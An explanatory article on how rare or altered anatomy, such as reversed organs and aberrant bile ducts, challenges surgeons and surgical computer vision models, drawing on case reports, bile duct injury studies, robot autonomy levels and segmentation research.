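# Unusual anatomy as a failure mode for computer vision in robotic surgery: reversed organs and other rare variants

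## What counts as unusual anatomy, and what does a surgical vision system do?

Surgeons now do much abdominal surgery through small cuts, using a screen that shows video from a camera inside the patient. A surgical vision model is a program, trained on recordings of past operations, that processes this video to identify organs, instruments, the current step of the operation, or whether the conditions for a safe next move are met. Some of these models provide guidance to surgeons, while others provide perception for experimental robots that carry out parts of an operation on their own.

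The recordings come mostly from people with ordinary anatomy. In other patients, the organs may sit in mirror-image positions, a duct or artery may follow an unusual course, or inflammation or earlier operations may have changed what the camera can see. Unusual anatomy covers all of these, whether the patient was born with them or acquired them. A model that mislabels a structure can lead a surgeon or a robot to cut the wrong one. Surgeons have studied this danger most closely in gallbladder removal.

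### Four kinds of unusual anatomy

Complete left-right reversal of the organs is called situs inversus totalis. The heart points to the right, the liver and gallbladder lie on the left, and the stomach and spleen on the right. Yokoi, Tajima and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of an intraoperative flipped monitor in laparoscopic surgery with situs inversus*, give a common estimate of 1 in 5,000 to 10,000 people. Estimates vary with the method of counting. The literature review in *Gastric cancer in a situs inversus totalis patient* lists 1 in 6,600 from chest X-rays and 1 in 6,200 from autopsies. It also lists three Japanese X-ray series with 28 cases among some 107,000 patients, or about 1 in 3,800. Enciu, Toma and colleagues (2022), in *Look beyond the Mirror*, cite a much lower hospital figure from 1949, roughly 1 in 20,000 admissions. They add that the rate at birth is hard to establish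 because the reversal can coexist with fatal defects.

The exact figure matters little for surgery. About one in ten people with the condition has gallstones, according to *Challenges Associated With Diverticular Bleeding in an Elderly Female Patient*, so some reversed patients do have gallbladder surgery. If they need it about as often as everyone else, a surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year should expect one such patient every 50 to 100 years. Enciu and colleagues searched three decades of publications on keyhole gallbladder removal in adults with total reversal and found only 121 patients, including their own.

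Partial reversal is harder to describe because the organs follow no single pattern. Doctors call it situs ambiguus or heterotaxy when several organs depart from the usual left-right arrangement without forming a mirror image. For example, the liver may lie across the midline. *Anatomical Hepatectomy in a Patient with Situs Inversus Totalis* cites a Japanese review of 250 cases with 4.3 total reversals for each partial one. Applying that ratio to the prevalence of total reversal suggests that very roughly 1 in 20,000 to 45,000 people have partial reversal, though published cases are a poor sample of a population. Which side the heart is on isn't much of a guide to where the other organs are. *Dextrocardia and asplenia in situs inversus totalis in a baby* reports that among people whose heart lies on the right, the abdominal organs are in their normal places in 32 to 35 percent, mirrored in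 35 to 39 percent, and in no clear arrangement in 26 to 28 percent.

Local variants change one organ, duct or vessel but leave the general layout intact. In a patient with a left-sided gallbladder, the liver is in its usual place and the gallbladder is to the left of the falciform ligament, the fold of tissue that ties the liver to the front wall of the abdomen. Some published reports have confused this with situs inversus, and Enciu and colleagues had to exclude them. In a related variant, a cord called the round ligament reaches the liver on the right. This occurs in 0.11 to 1.2 percent of people, according to the same hepatectomy report, often with abnormal vessels inside the liver. Horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are fused at their lower ends, affects about 1 person in 500, according to *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025). It doesn't affect a gallbladder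 operation, but it matters a good deal for a kidney operation or a program that counts kidneys in a scan.

The local variants that matter most near the gallbladder are aberrant bile ducts and hepatic arteries. They include an extra duct that drains part of the liver, a cystic duct that joins the main duct unusually high or low, and an artery to the liver that crosses the surgeon's path. Surgeons meet these variants far more often than reversed organs. A single percentage for how common they are means little without a definition, because the count depends on how small a departure from typical anatomy qualifies and on whether the investigator examines scans, operations or cadavers.

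Disease and earlier surgery produce the remaining kind of unusual anatomy. An inflamed gallbladder has a thick wall and sticks to its neighbours, so the borders between structures disappear. Earlier operations leave scar tissue and sometimes a missing or rerouted organ. The patient's anatomy may have been ordinary a month before. How common this is depends on the patients, but it is clearly not rare. Among the 121 patients with reversed organs in Enciu and colleagues' paper, 32 had acute inflammation of the gallbladder, a little over a quarter. That figure comes from case reports and can't be applied to gallbladder patients in general, but it does show that one person can have more than one kind of unusual anatomy.

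Mayer and colleagues observe that atypical variants are individually rare but collectively affect a substantial portion of patients, though they give no total. Horseshoe kidney, a right-sided round ligament and situs inversus totalis together affect between about 1 in 310 and 1 in 70 people, assuming that few people have more than one of them. Nearly all of those cases come from the first two conditions. The estimate excludes aberrant ducts and arteries, as well as inflamed or scarred abdomens. A hospital can go years without seeing a fully reversed patient, but it will see some anatomy that differs from the textbook at least once a month.

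### Reversal is often not a clean mirror image

Flipping the image is sometimes enough to handle situs inversus totalis, but other anomalies can accompany the reversal. Yokoi and colleagues examined their own patient with three-dimensional CT before a bowel operation and found no vascular anomaly apart from the inversion itself. They also list anomalies from earlier reports, including a missing spleen or several small ones, anomalies of the liver and bile ducts, a bowel that failed to rotate into place before birth, a partly absent pancreas, and a portal vein (the large vein that carries blood from the gut to the liver) running in front of the first part of the bowel instead of behind it.

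It is unclear how often this happens, and the published figures vary widely. Yokoi and colleagues repeat an estimate that cardiovascular anomalies are ten times as frequent in these patients as in people with normal anatomy. The hepatectomy report gives a figure of 73.1 percent for patients in the Japanese case review, whereas the report on the baby with dextrocardia gives a rate of congenital heart disease of 0 to 10 percent when heart and abdomen are both reversed. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the Japanese review included partial reversals, "cardiovascular anomalies" is a wider category than heart disease, and doctors are more likely to write up a patient with something else wrong. In the gastric cancer literature, 3 of 32 patients with situs inversus totalis had vessel anomalies. A cautious conclusion is that the risk is raised, but that no single percentage deserves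 much weight.

A patient with reversed organs may not be an exact mirror image of the usual anatomy. Suvarna, Gupta and Amtul (2023), in *Left-sided cholecystitis in a patient with situs inversus totalis*, describe a 41-year-old woman who came to an emergency department with pain in the upper right of her abdomen. Scans showed an inflamed gallbladder on the left, total reversal of her organs, and a malformed, winding portal vein with a history of clots. Her doctors first referred her for open surgery, then chose to wait, partly because of that vein. Flipping the camera image left to right would put such a patient's organs on the expected sides, but it would not correct for the malformed vein.

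### Removing a gallbladder

The gallbladder is a pouch on the underside of the liver that stores bile. A short tube, the cystic duct, connects it to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. The small cystic artery supplies the gallbladder with blood. People can live without a gallbladder, and the most common reason for removing it is gallstones. Keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder is called laparoscopic cholecystectomy.

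The surgeon inflates the abdomen with gas, inserts a camera near the navel, and passes instruments through a few more small openings, one below the breastbone and the others under the right ribs. An assistant grasps the top of the gallbladder and pushes it up over the liver to expose the hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the main bile duct and the liver. The surgeon clears away the fat and fibrous tissue that fill the triangle to find the duct and the artery, then closes both with clips and cuts them. Finally, the surgeon peels the gallbladder off the liver and pulls it out through one of the openings.

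Clipping and cutting cannot be undone. A surgeon who has been dissecting in the wrong place can usually stop and look again, but a cut through the main bile duct is already an injury. Such injuries are rare but cause lasting harm, and most result from misidentifying the anatomy rather than from a slip of the hand, according to earlier research summarised in *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026). Typically the surgeon has mistaken the main duct for the cystic duct.

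Strasberg and colleagues introduced the critical view of safety in 1995 to prevent this mistake. Guidelines ask surgeons to establish it before they apply a clip. It has three conditions:

- The hepatocystic triangle is clear of fat and fibrous tissue.
- The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the cystic plate, the fibrous layer that holds it to the liver.
- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

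These conditions don't depend on left or right, so a patient with reversed organs can meet all of them. But a local variant, such as a second cystic artery or a stray duct, leaves three structures in view where the rule allows two. The surgeon then has to identify the extra one before clipping anything.

The conditions are also less clear-cut in a video than on paper. Xiang and colleagues note that surgeons often believe they have reached the critical view when reviewers of the recording disagree. They used a collection of 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries, made for a public competition by SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal surgeons. Each video ends when the surgeon places the first clip. Three experts judged each video, and a model learns from their majority vote, which was quite often split. Of the 700 videos set aside for training, 495 fell short of the critical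 view, but in 135 of those, one expert had judged the view sufficient.

### What surgical vision models output

The most familiar output is an outline of each structure. The model assigns every pixel in a frame to a class such as liver, gallbladder, cystic duct or instrument, and the screen shows the result as coloured regions. Engineers call this semantic segmentation. Gumbs, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *The Advances in Computer Vision That Are Enabling More Autonomous Actions*, rank it as the hardest in a series of tasks. The easiest is recognising that a picture contains a gallbladder, followed by drawing a box around it and then separating several objects in one picture. Segmentation has to keep objects apart even where they overlap, and a robot needs roughly that precision to locate its instruments relative to the tissue.

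Other models follow the operation through time. They recognise the current step, such as clearing the triangle or clipping, and some recognise the surgeon's individual gestures. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review led from King's College London, also describes models that mark "go" and "no-go" zones, where dissection is safe or dangerous. Some models judge safety conditions, mainly the critical view, and return a probability that each condition holds.

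None of these outputs is a judgement on whether the patient's anatomy is typical. An ordinary segmentation model divides every image among a fixed list of classes, which doesn't include "a duct that should not be here". The condition that only two structures enter the gallbladder comes closest to a test for unusual anatomy, but it covers one small region late in the dissection.

Much of this software works after the operation. Touch Surgery, made by the device company Medtronic, can annotate a recording and email it to the surgeon five minutes after the case ends, according to the King's College review. The annotated recording is useful for training and record-keeping, but it arrives too late to prevent an injury. To work in real time, a model has to keep pace with the camera and can use only the frames that have already arrived. It also has to produce an answer before the surgeon or robot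 acts, and the answer should not flicker from one frame to the next.

The system of Xiang and colleagues samples one frame per second over the 90 seconds before the first clip and scores each frame for the critical view. It confirms the view when the lowest score from the last three seconds passes a threshold, so a single high-scoring frame is not enough. Otherwise, it asks the surgeon to keep checking. Raising the threshold reduces false confirmations but also leaves more adequate views unconfirmed. On 300 test videos, a threshold chosen in the standard way wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed videos, which only one of three experts had accepted. A stricter threshold wrongly confirmed 2, but the share of adequate videos that the system confirmed on time fell from 35 to 10 percent.

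One frame per second is enough for an advisory check before the surgeon applies a clip. A robot that steers by the camera needs a higher frame rate, because the image determines its next movement and soft tissue shifts as soon as it is pulled.

### Who controls the robot

"Robotic surgery" usually means that a surgeon sits at a console and moves handles, while robotic arms at the operating table reproduce the movements on a smaller scale. The robot steadies the surgeon's hand but makes no decisions. Researchers rate the autonomy of surgical robots from 0 to 5, on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. The level names below come from *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, and other authors word them slightly differently.

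| Level | Name | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Nothing by itself | Hand-held instruments |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Reproduces the surgeon's movements | da Vinci console robot |
| 2 | Task-level autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
| 3 | Supervised autonomy | Draws up a plan for the individual patient and executes it while the surgeon watches | TSolution One, which mills bone for joint replacement |
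| 4 | High-level autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a physician's control | Disputed |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Acts with no clinician involved | None in surgery |

Most surgical robots in clinical use are at the low end of the autonomy scale. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) identified 49 surgical robots among the clearances that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued from 2015 to 2023. They classified 42 as Level 1, four as Level 2 and three as Level 3. The Level 3 robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles.

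Researchers apply the scale differently. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, rate robotic bone milling at Level 4, together with laser eye surgery, while Lee and colleagues rate bone milling at Level 3. Gumbs and colleagues consider a machine autonomous if it alters tissue by itself once a surgeon has approved the plan, though they concede that this autonomy is "programmed rather than learned". In their examples, the surgeon fixes the plan in advance, and the target can be held still or located precisely, as when a bone is registered to a scan or an eye is docked to a laser. In gallbladder surgery, the anatomy is soft and moves, and the surgeon uncovers much of it only during the operation.

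For this kind of surgery, the surgeon remains in control. Medtronic (2026) announced in November that the FDA had cleared its Hugo robot for general surgery, including gallbladder removal. Hugo is a conventional robot that the surgeon operates from a console. Senhance, one of the Level 2 robots in the FDA review, is also meant for general surgery. It can steer its own camera, and its maker advertises automatic identification of anatomical structures, but the surgeon still performs the operation. The King's College review, published in May 2026, describes surgical robots generally as having limited autonomy for single tasks, with perception, decisions and execution still relying on direct clinician control. Robots that carry out steps of a gallbladder removal by themselves are research systems, and researchers have tested them on organs taken from pigs.

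## How do surgeons cope when organs are not where they expect them?

Surgeons, like vision models, learn mostly on patients with ordinary anatomy, so their record with unusual anatomy is the natural baseline for judging a model or a robot. Surgeons usually manage well when they know the whole abdomen is reversed, at least in published cases, but they do much worse when they mistake one duct for another.

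### How a surgeon cuts the wrong duct

*Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries* (Way, Stewart and colleagues, 2003) analysed 252 major injuries from keyhole gallbladder removal. It compared the surgeons' notes with X-rays, findings from later repair operations and, for 22 patients, unedited video of the original operation. Many surgeons had dictated their notes before anyone knew of an injury, so the notes record what the surgeons believed at the time.

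The team then sorted the injuries by the error that caused them. Misperception meant deliberately cutting one duct in the belief that it was another, or damaging an unseen duct that the surgeon thought was a safe distance away. An error of knowledge or judgement meant departing from the standard strategy, or attempting keyhole surgery where it was inappropriate. An error of skill meant clumsy work, such as accidentally cutting a duct that the surgeon had identified correctly. On these definitions, misperception was the primary cause in 97 percent of cases and poor skill in 3 percent.

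The definition of misperception is broad enough to include careless looking. The series includes no uninjured patients, so it can't show how often surgeons meet the same illusion without causing an injury. But a separate review, *Laparoscopic bile duct injury* (Dekker and Hugh, 2008), reached a similar conclusion. It attributed 42 of 49 injuries to a misidentified duct, and in 70 percent of cases the surgeon did not recognise the injury during the operation.

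The most common injury in Way and colleagues' series, at 61 percent of cases, was a cut right through the main bile duct. In the videos, connective tissue held the neck of the gallbladder against the main duct and hid the cystic duct. When the surgeon pulled on the gallbladder, the main duct stood out and seemed to run straight into it, as the cystic duct should. In six of the 13 videos of this injury, the surgeon pulled mainly towards the patient's head instead of sideways, which lined up the two ducts and strengthened the illusion. Clearing away the tissue made the main duct look even more like the cystic duct, because it now moved with the gallbladder. Heavy inflammation was not to blame in these videos, and the surgeons dissected cleanly.

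Three-quarters of the surgeons in the series finished the operation without suspecting an injury. In hindsight, the videos contained clues, such as clips that did not reach all the way across the duct because it was wider than a cystic duct. The upper part of the main duct came into view in eight operations, and in four of those the surgeon did not notice it. Way and colleagues could find nothing on the tapes to explain why the surgeons in the other four noticed it.

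They attribute the failure to confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against a judgement already made. In 88 operations the surgeon saw what looked like an extra duct or a bile leak, and in 33 of these the surgeon explained it away, most often as a harmless accessory duct. So a surgeon's report of unusual anatomy can itself result from the mistake.

The X-rays taken during surgery are the most telling part of the study. A cholangiogram is an X-ray taken after the surgeon injects a contrast liquid into the bile ducts. Of 60 that surgeons took as a matter of routine, 43 showed the injury, but the surgeons read only nine of those correctly. Of 18 that they took because they already suspected an injury, 17 led them to it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the suspicious surgeons had other evidence to go on. Still, it suggests that a good picture does little for a surgeon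 who is not in doubt, and the same may be true of a warning on a screen.

Most of these surgeons mistook one ordinary duct for another because tissue made the two look alike. Rare variants did matter in the 10 percent of injuries that involved the right hepatic duct, which drains the right side of the liver. In all three videos of this injury, the right and left ducts joined unusually low, and the surgeon mistook the right duct for the cystic duct. *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury Associated with Anomalies* likewise lists the main duct and an aberrant right hepatic duct as the structures surgeons most often mistake for the cystic duct.

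A variant can also cause harm after the surgeon has noticed it. Moo-Young, Picus and colleagues (2010), in *Common Bile Duct Injury following Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy in the Setting of Sinistroposition*, describe a 64-year-old woman whose left-sided gallbladder was discovered only during the operation. Her bile ducts were also highly aberrant, and she returned three days later with jaundice from a bile duct injury.

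### Operating on a mirror image

Complete reversal is much harder to overlook, because a scan or the first look through the camera reveals it. Before then it can cause confusion, because patients do not always feel gallbladder pain on the left, where the gallbladder is. McKay and Blake (2005), in *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy in situs inversus totalis*, cite older cases in which 30 percent of patients felt the pain only in the middle of the upper abdomen and 10 percent felt it on the right. Enciu and colleagues' patient had already undergone one failed operation as a child, when a surgeon looked for her appendix on the usual side and could not find it.

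When a patient's organs are reversed, handling the instruments is as much a problem as recognising the anatomy. Surgeons normally move the equipment, the staff and the ports (the small openings for the instruments) to the opposite side. A right-handed surgeon must then either dissect with the left hand or cross one arm over the other. McKay and Blake solved this by having the assistant hold the gallbladder, which left the surgeon's right hand free. Bhargava, Vaddavalli and colleagues (2023), in *Two Surgeons' Technique for Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy in Situs Inversus*, divided the dissection between two right-handed surgeons, one clearing the front of the hepatocystic triangle and the other the back. Enciu and colleagues put the surgeon between the patient's legs and finished in 36 minutes, but they still viewed the triangle from the outer side towards the midline, the reverse of what they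 were used to.

In a review of 121 patients, surgeons used a mirrored version of the standard American port placement in 94 cases and a mirrored French one in 12. They operated through a single incision in nine cases and used new port arrangements in six. Every patient had an ultrasound scan, and about half also had CT or MRI before surgery. Operations with this extra imaging were somewhat shorter. Of the 103 surgeons whose handedness was recorded, 93 were right-handed and seven left-handed. The left-handers were faster, with a median of 47.5 minutes compared with 70 for right-handers, but only four of the seven reported a time, so this is weak evidence for seeking out a left-handed surgeon.

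None of the 121 patients died, none needed conversion to open surgery, and one had a complication, stones left behind in the bile duct. These outcomes may be better than is typical, because all the patients come from single case reports or series of at most six, and most of the reports describe the surgeon as experienced. Surgeons have little reason to write up a difficult operation in which they injured the patient.

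Even with complete reporting, 121 patients would be too few to show whether reversed organs raise the risk of bile duct injury. *When Critical View of Safety Fails* gives the usual rate of this injury in keyhole gallbladder removal as 0.3 to 0.7 percent. At that rate, the expected number among 121 patients is less than one. If reversal raised the risk to 2.4 percent, several times the usual rate, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no injuries.

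Bile duct injuries have occurred in patients with reversed organs. *Complete Common Bile Duct Injury after Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy in Situs Inversus Totalis* (Aburayya, Obeidat and colleagues, 2024) reports one and cites another from 2017, in a 61-year-old man whose surgeon had converted the operation to open. The 2017 case falls within the years Enciu and colleagues searched but does not appear in their totals. Two months later, Meira-Júnior, Ramos-Aranda and colleagues (2024) published a third case in *Bile Duct Injury Repair in a Patient with Situs Inversus Totalis*, apparently believing it was the first. That injury had happened about ten years earlier and was published only because the original repair narrowed and the patient needed another operation. It is hard to know how many similar cases have gone unpublished.

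Aburayya and colleagues describe a 41-year-old woman whose doctors knew before surgery that her organs were reversed. She had an acutely inflamed gallbladder and went straight from the emergency room to the operating room after an ultrasound scan. The surgeon tried to mirror the port positions but ended up working with crossed hands, and never established the critical view of safety. The patient went home the next day but returned four days later with fever and jaundice. Scans showed that clips had completely blocked the duct carrying bile out of the liver. The repair team later counted nine clips and found that several of the arteries to her liver arose from unusual places, which her doctors had not known before the injury.

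### The second monitor at Gifu

A surgeon who mentally flips the picture relies on the patient being a true mirror image. *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy with common bile duct exploration for choledocholithiasis* (Krishna, Raja and Pottakkat, 2025) describes an operation on a patient with reversed organs whose portal vein was not where a mirror image would put it. One passage places the vein behind and to one side of the bile duct, while another has it crossing in front of the duct. The surgeons advised staying close to the duct and avoiding unnecessary dissection around it.

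Yokoi and colleagues at Gifu University in Japan treated a 41-year-old man who had known since childhood that his organs were reversed. His blood level of a tumour marker was raised, and scans showed a cystic growth at the root of his appendix with an enlarged lymph node nearby. The surgeons planned to remove the end of the small bowel and the beginning of the colon through small incisions. Before operating, they used three-dimensional CT to rule out any vessel anomaly beyond the reversal. They could then rehearse by watching videos of similar operations in ordinary patients, flipped left to right.

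In the operating room, the surgeons reversed the positions of the ports and the staff and put two monitors at the patient's head. The central monitor showed the true camera image, and the other showed it flipped so that the organs appeared on their usual sides. They flipped the image with the mirror setting in the monitor's menu, so they needed no special equipment.

The surgeons operated from the true image and paused from time to time to look across at the flipped one and check where they were. The team judged it difficult and dangerous to operate from the flipped image, where an instrument moved to the left appears to go right. A robot would face the same mismatch if engineers flipped its camera image but not its movements.

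The surgeons needed to check their progress and direction. They had trouble judging how far they had freed the bowel from its attachments. The duodenum, the first part of the small bowel, and the vessels running to the testicle appeared from unfamiliar directions, and one bend of the colon was closer than they expected. Sometimes they found that they had been dissecting in a direction they had not intended. Large movements and orientation confused them more than close-up work, because magnified tissue looks much the same either way round. Staff who were not operating also watched the flipped monitor and offered suggestions.

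The operation took 119 minutes and the patient recovered without complications. The growth turned out to be inflammation, not a tumour. This is one bowel operation with no comparison, and the claim that the second monitor prevented errors rests on the surgeons' own impression. That impression is plausible because the flipped image let them recognise the anatomy from ordinary visual experience while they guided their hands by the true image.

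### Console robots and fluorescent dye

Surgeons have also used console-controlled robots to operate on patients with reversed organs. *Technical Considerations for Robotic Cholecystectomy in Situs Inversus Totalis* (Meredith, Koenig and colleagues, 2025) describes the removal of a 54-year-old woman's gallbladder with a da Vinci Xi. The team knew of only three earlier robotic cases in people with total reversal. Because the surgeon worked from the console, the team did not have to work out where the surgeon and assistant should stand, and the jointed instruments made awkward angles easier to reach.

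CT and MRI before the operation had shown no abnormal ducts or vessels, but the team still considered it essential to check the bile ducts with indocyanine green, a dye that the liver passes into the bile and that glows under near-infrared light. The glow on the surgeon's screen confirmed how the cystic duct joined the main duct. The surgeon then clipped and cut the cystic duct and two branches of the cystic artery. This made three structures, so the rule of "two structures only" could not be applied literally. The console time was 90 minutes, including 20 spent on scar tissue from an earlier operation. The patient was well a year later.

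The dye's supporters like it partly because they find it easy to read. Rungsakulkij and Tangtawee (2017), in *Fluorescence cholangiography during laparoscopic cholecystectomy in a patient with situs inversus totalis*, say that it needs no X-rays and has no learning curve. If so, it might avoid some of the misreadings that Way and colleagues found with cholangiograms. A few successful cases aren't enough to establish that, and a surgeon still has to identify each glowing tube.

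The dye may not show all the ducts either. In *Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy in Situs Inversus Totalis With Combined Indocyanine Green Fluorescence*, Takeda, Otani and colleagues (2025) used both the dye and X-ray in a 75-year-old woman. The dye showed the cystic duct and the main duct below it in real time, while the X-ray clearly outlined the common hepatic duct higher up, where Aburayya and colleagues' patient was injured.

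Reports of robotic surgery on other organs suggest that the difficulty depends on the operation. *Robot-Assisted Gastrectomy and Sigmoid Colectomy with Situs Inversus Totalis* (Hara, Ikeno and colleagues, 2025) describes removing part of the stomach and part of the colon from the same patient, with trouble only outside the stomach operation. This fits Enciu and colleagues' remark that stomach surgery seems somewhat easier in patients with reversed organs, arguably because the stomach lies near the midline. *Robotic hemi-colectomy for ascending colon cancer* (Kato, Hirokawa and colleagues, 2024) reports a colon operation that was completed without complications but required unusual port placement.

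### When the anatomy stays unclear

A surgeon who can't tell which structure is which has several alternatives to guessing, but these help only if the surgeon notices the problem. In Way and colleagues' series, 188 of the 252 surgeons had not noticed it.

The simplest way to cope is to pause, as the Gifu team did repeatedly. Surgeons can sometimes postpone the whole operation. McKay and Blake's patient, whose condition settled over two or three days, went home and came back for planned surgery, which gave the staff time to prepare a mirrored operating room.

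The next step is more imaging. Way and colleagues recommend a cholangiogram whenever the surgeon has trouble identifying the cystic duct or suspects an anomaly. Enciu and colleagues suggest ultrasound during the operation, especially if the patient has had no CT or MRI. The surgeon can also call in a colleague, who may find it easier to question an identification they haven't committed to. Aburayya and colleagues would refer patients with known reversal to a specialist in liver and bile duct surgery before the operation.

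Converting to open surgery lets the surgeon feel the tissue as well as see it. Way and colleagues suspect that the loss of touch is the main reason cutting through the main duct became more common with keyhole surgery. Unclear anatomy is a frequent reason for converting. *Bile Duct Injuries Following Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* attributes 38 of 45 conversions to anatomical difficulty. Meredith and colleagues had planned the line of an open incision on their patient's left side in case they needed it. But surgeons can still hold a mistaken belief about the anatomy after opening the abdomen. In Way and colleagues' series, surgeons converted 33 operations because they could not see well enough, but discovered the injury in only six of them.

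Citing emergency surgery guidelines, Meira-Júnior and colleagues advise a surgeon who finds an injury and has no specialist at hand to leave a drain and transfer the patient. The first surgeon to operate on their patient had tried to repair the injury immediately.

The last option is to remove only part of the gallbladder. The surgeon leaves the portion nearest the ducts to avoid dissecting where the anatomy is unclear. According to *Bile Duct Injuries Following Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, this is justified when scarring around the hepatocystic triangle makes full removal dangerous. The remnant may cause problems later, but the main bile duct stays intact.

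## Why would a vision model misread a rare anatomy?

A surgeon operating on a reversed abdomen for the first time can reason from a scan, or rehearse with a flipped video as the Gifu team did. A vision model can rely only on what it learned from its training images and what its developers built in, and both are usually based on ordinary anatomy.

### Too few rare patients

Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 has situs inversus totalis, and that these people have gallbladder surgery as often as everyone else. The chance that a collection of 1,000 gallbladder operations includes at least one such patient is then 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10 percent. For a 95 percent chance, developers would need about 30,000 operations, or about 15,000 at the higher estimate of 1 in 5,000.

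One patient is also far too few for a model to learn from. Developers would have to collect a million operations to expect 100 patients with reversed organs at the lower rate.

Xiang and colleagues used 1,000 SAGES videos from 24 countries. That variety helps stop a model from learning the habits of a single hospital, but it doesn't make rare anatomy more common in the data. The 300 test videos have about a 3 percent chance of including a patient with reversed organs. If there were one and the model failed on it completely, its overall accuracy would drop by a third of a percentage point, which probably nobody would notice.

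Collections with outlined organs are smaller still, because someone has to draw or correct the outlines. *ATLAS* (de Jong, Jaspers and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them. The last column below assumes one patient per video and a prevalence of 1 in 10,000.

| Collection | Labelled frames | Videos | Chance of any reversed patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CholecSeg8k | 8,080 | 17 | 0.2% |
| Dresden Surgical Anatomy Dataset | 13,195 | 32 | 0.3% |
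| Endoscapes-Seg50 | 493 | 50 | 0.5% |
| ATLAS-120k | 121,018 | 100 | 1.0% |

A dataset can have many frames but little variety in anatomy. ATLAS-120k has 15 times as many frames as CholecSeg8k but only six times as many videos, and a thousand frames of one gallbladder still show one person's anatomy. When de Jong and colleagues trained their model on 40 percent of the frames in each clip, it did nearly as well as when they used all of them. Reinke, Li and colleagues warn in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) that testers who ignore how frames are grouped by video can understate their uncertainty and miss serious failures.

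Local variants are less rare. At the rates given earlier, 1,000 operations should include between 1 and 12 patients with a right-sided round ligament. Developers can also seek out patients with rare anatomy, but the 121 patients with reversed organs in Enciu and colleagues' review came from three decades of publications, and a case report doesn't always include usable video.

Scarcity also affects which rules a model learns. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average error, and a mistake on one patient in 10,000 barely changes the average. So training does almost nothing to correct a rule that fails on that patient but works for the other 9,999.

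### Position and neighbours as shortcuts

One such rule is to identify a structure by its position or by what lies next to it. Researchers call this a shortcut. The model relies on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer, and it fails when that cue is absent or misleading.

Seidlitz, Sellner and colleagues (2024) tested for this directly in *Handling Geometric Domain Shifts in Semantic Segmentation*, using photographs of open surgery on pigs. They trained models to label 19 classes, mostly organs and tissues, and then changed the surroundings in the test images. In some images they blanked out everything except one organ, and in others they blanked out only one organ. They also took real photographs in which surgical cloth covered all the organs but one, or gloved hands hid part of the view.

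The results were scored with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. A model that processed the whole picture scored 0.83 on ordinary colour images. On the altered and obstructed images, its score fell by between 10 and 46 percent, depending on the test. Another model classified each pixel without using its neighbours. It was less accurate on the ordinary images, but its score did not fall when organs were isolated or removed. The difference suggests that the whole-picture model had relied on the organs' surroundings.

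In a version of the model that used 100 bands of light instead of ordinary colour, the largest drop in the removal test was in how well the model found the gallbladder after the team blanked out the liver. The liver normally makes up 84 percent of the gallbladder's border, and blanking it out left the gallbladder itself unchanged.

The team also reduced the problem by cutting organs out of some training images and pasting them, with their labels, into others, which made neighbouring organs a less reliable cue. Scores on the altered images returned to about the ordinary level, and scores on ordinary images rose slightly. So a model doesn't have to depend this heavily on context. But the images showed healthy pigs with covered or missing organs, not patients born with unusual ones. A keyhole camera also shows fewer neighbouring organs and more distorted tissue.

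Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can have a similar problem. In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) rotated and flipped slices of abdominal CT scans and asked four of these models whether one structure lay to the left or right of another. They told the models to answer from the image, not from knowledge of anatomy. GPT-4o was right 50.6 percent of the time, no better than chance, yet 75.7 percent of its answers would have been correct for a standard body.

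When the researchers replaced the organ names with letters printed on the image, GPT-4o's accuracy across all the position questions rose above 85 percent. So the model could compare two positions, but the names brought in an anatomical prior, a learned expectation of where those organs belong. Pixtral showed a weaker version of this pattern, and the other two models were near chance whichever way the team scored them. These are general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025, so the result can't show how strong the prior is in a model trained on surgical video. However, Mayer and colleagues found that newer models made similar errors on real variants.

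### Context by design

De Jong and colleagues designed the ATLAS model to use context, as surgeons do. Neighbouring tissues often have the same colour and texture, and fat, blood or smoke can hide them, so surgeons rely partly on knowing which operation they are performing and how far it has got.

ATLAS divides each video frame into small square patches and processes them together with 105 learned vectors, called queries. A hundred of these each propose one structure and its outline. Another represents the type of operation and is trained to predict it from a list of 14. The last four represent the phase of the operation. They need no phase labels, because training makes their output similar for frames from the same short stretch of video and different for frames from elsewhere.

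All patches and queries pass through the same layers, so the operation and its phase directly influence a region's label. The queries also carry over from one frame to the next.

On 20 test videos, the full model had a Dice score of 0.70 and a boundary error of 0.17 of the image diagonal, with a structure the model missed entirely counting as 1. Removing the phase queries lowered the Dice score to 0.67 and raised the boundary error to 0.23. Removing the query for the type of operation had less effect, with a Dice score of 0.69 and a boundary error of 0.19. The team suggests that the type of operation may already be fairly obvious from the picture.

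In an earlier version, *Surgical Anatomy Recognition with Context Learning using Foundation Representations* (de Jong, Jaspers and colleagues, 2026), the apparent gain was much larger. Adding the context queries raised the mean Dice score from 0.36 to 0.49, but part of that gain was a recovery, because the previous step, which carried information between frames, had lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.36. The two versions also use different label lists and scoring, so their scores aren't comparable. Context helped on ordinary test videos in both versions.

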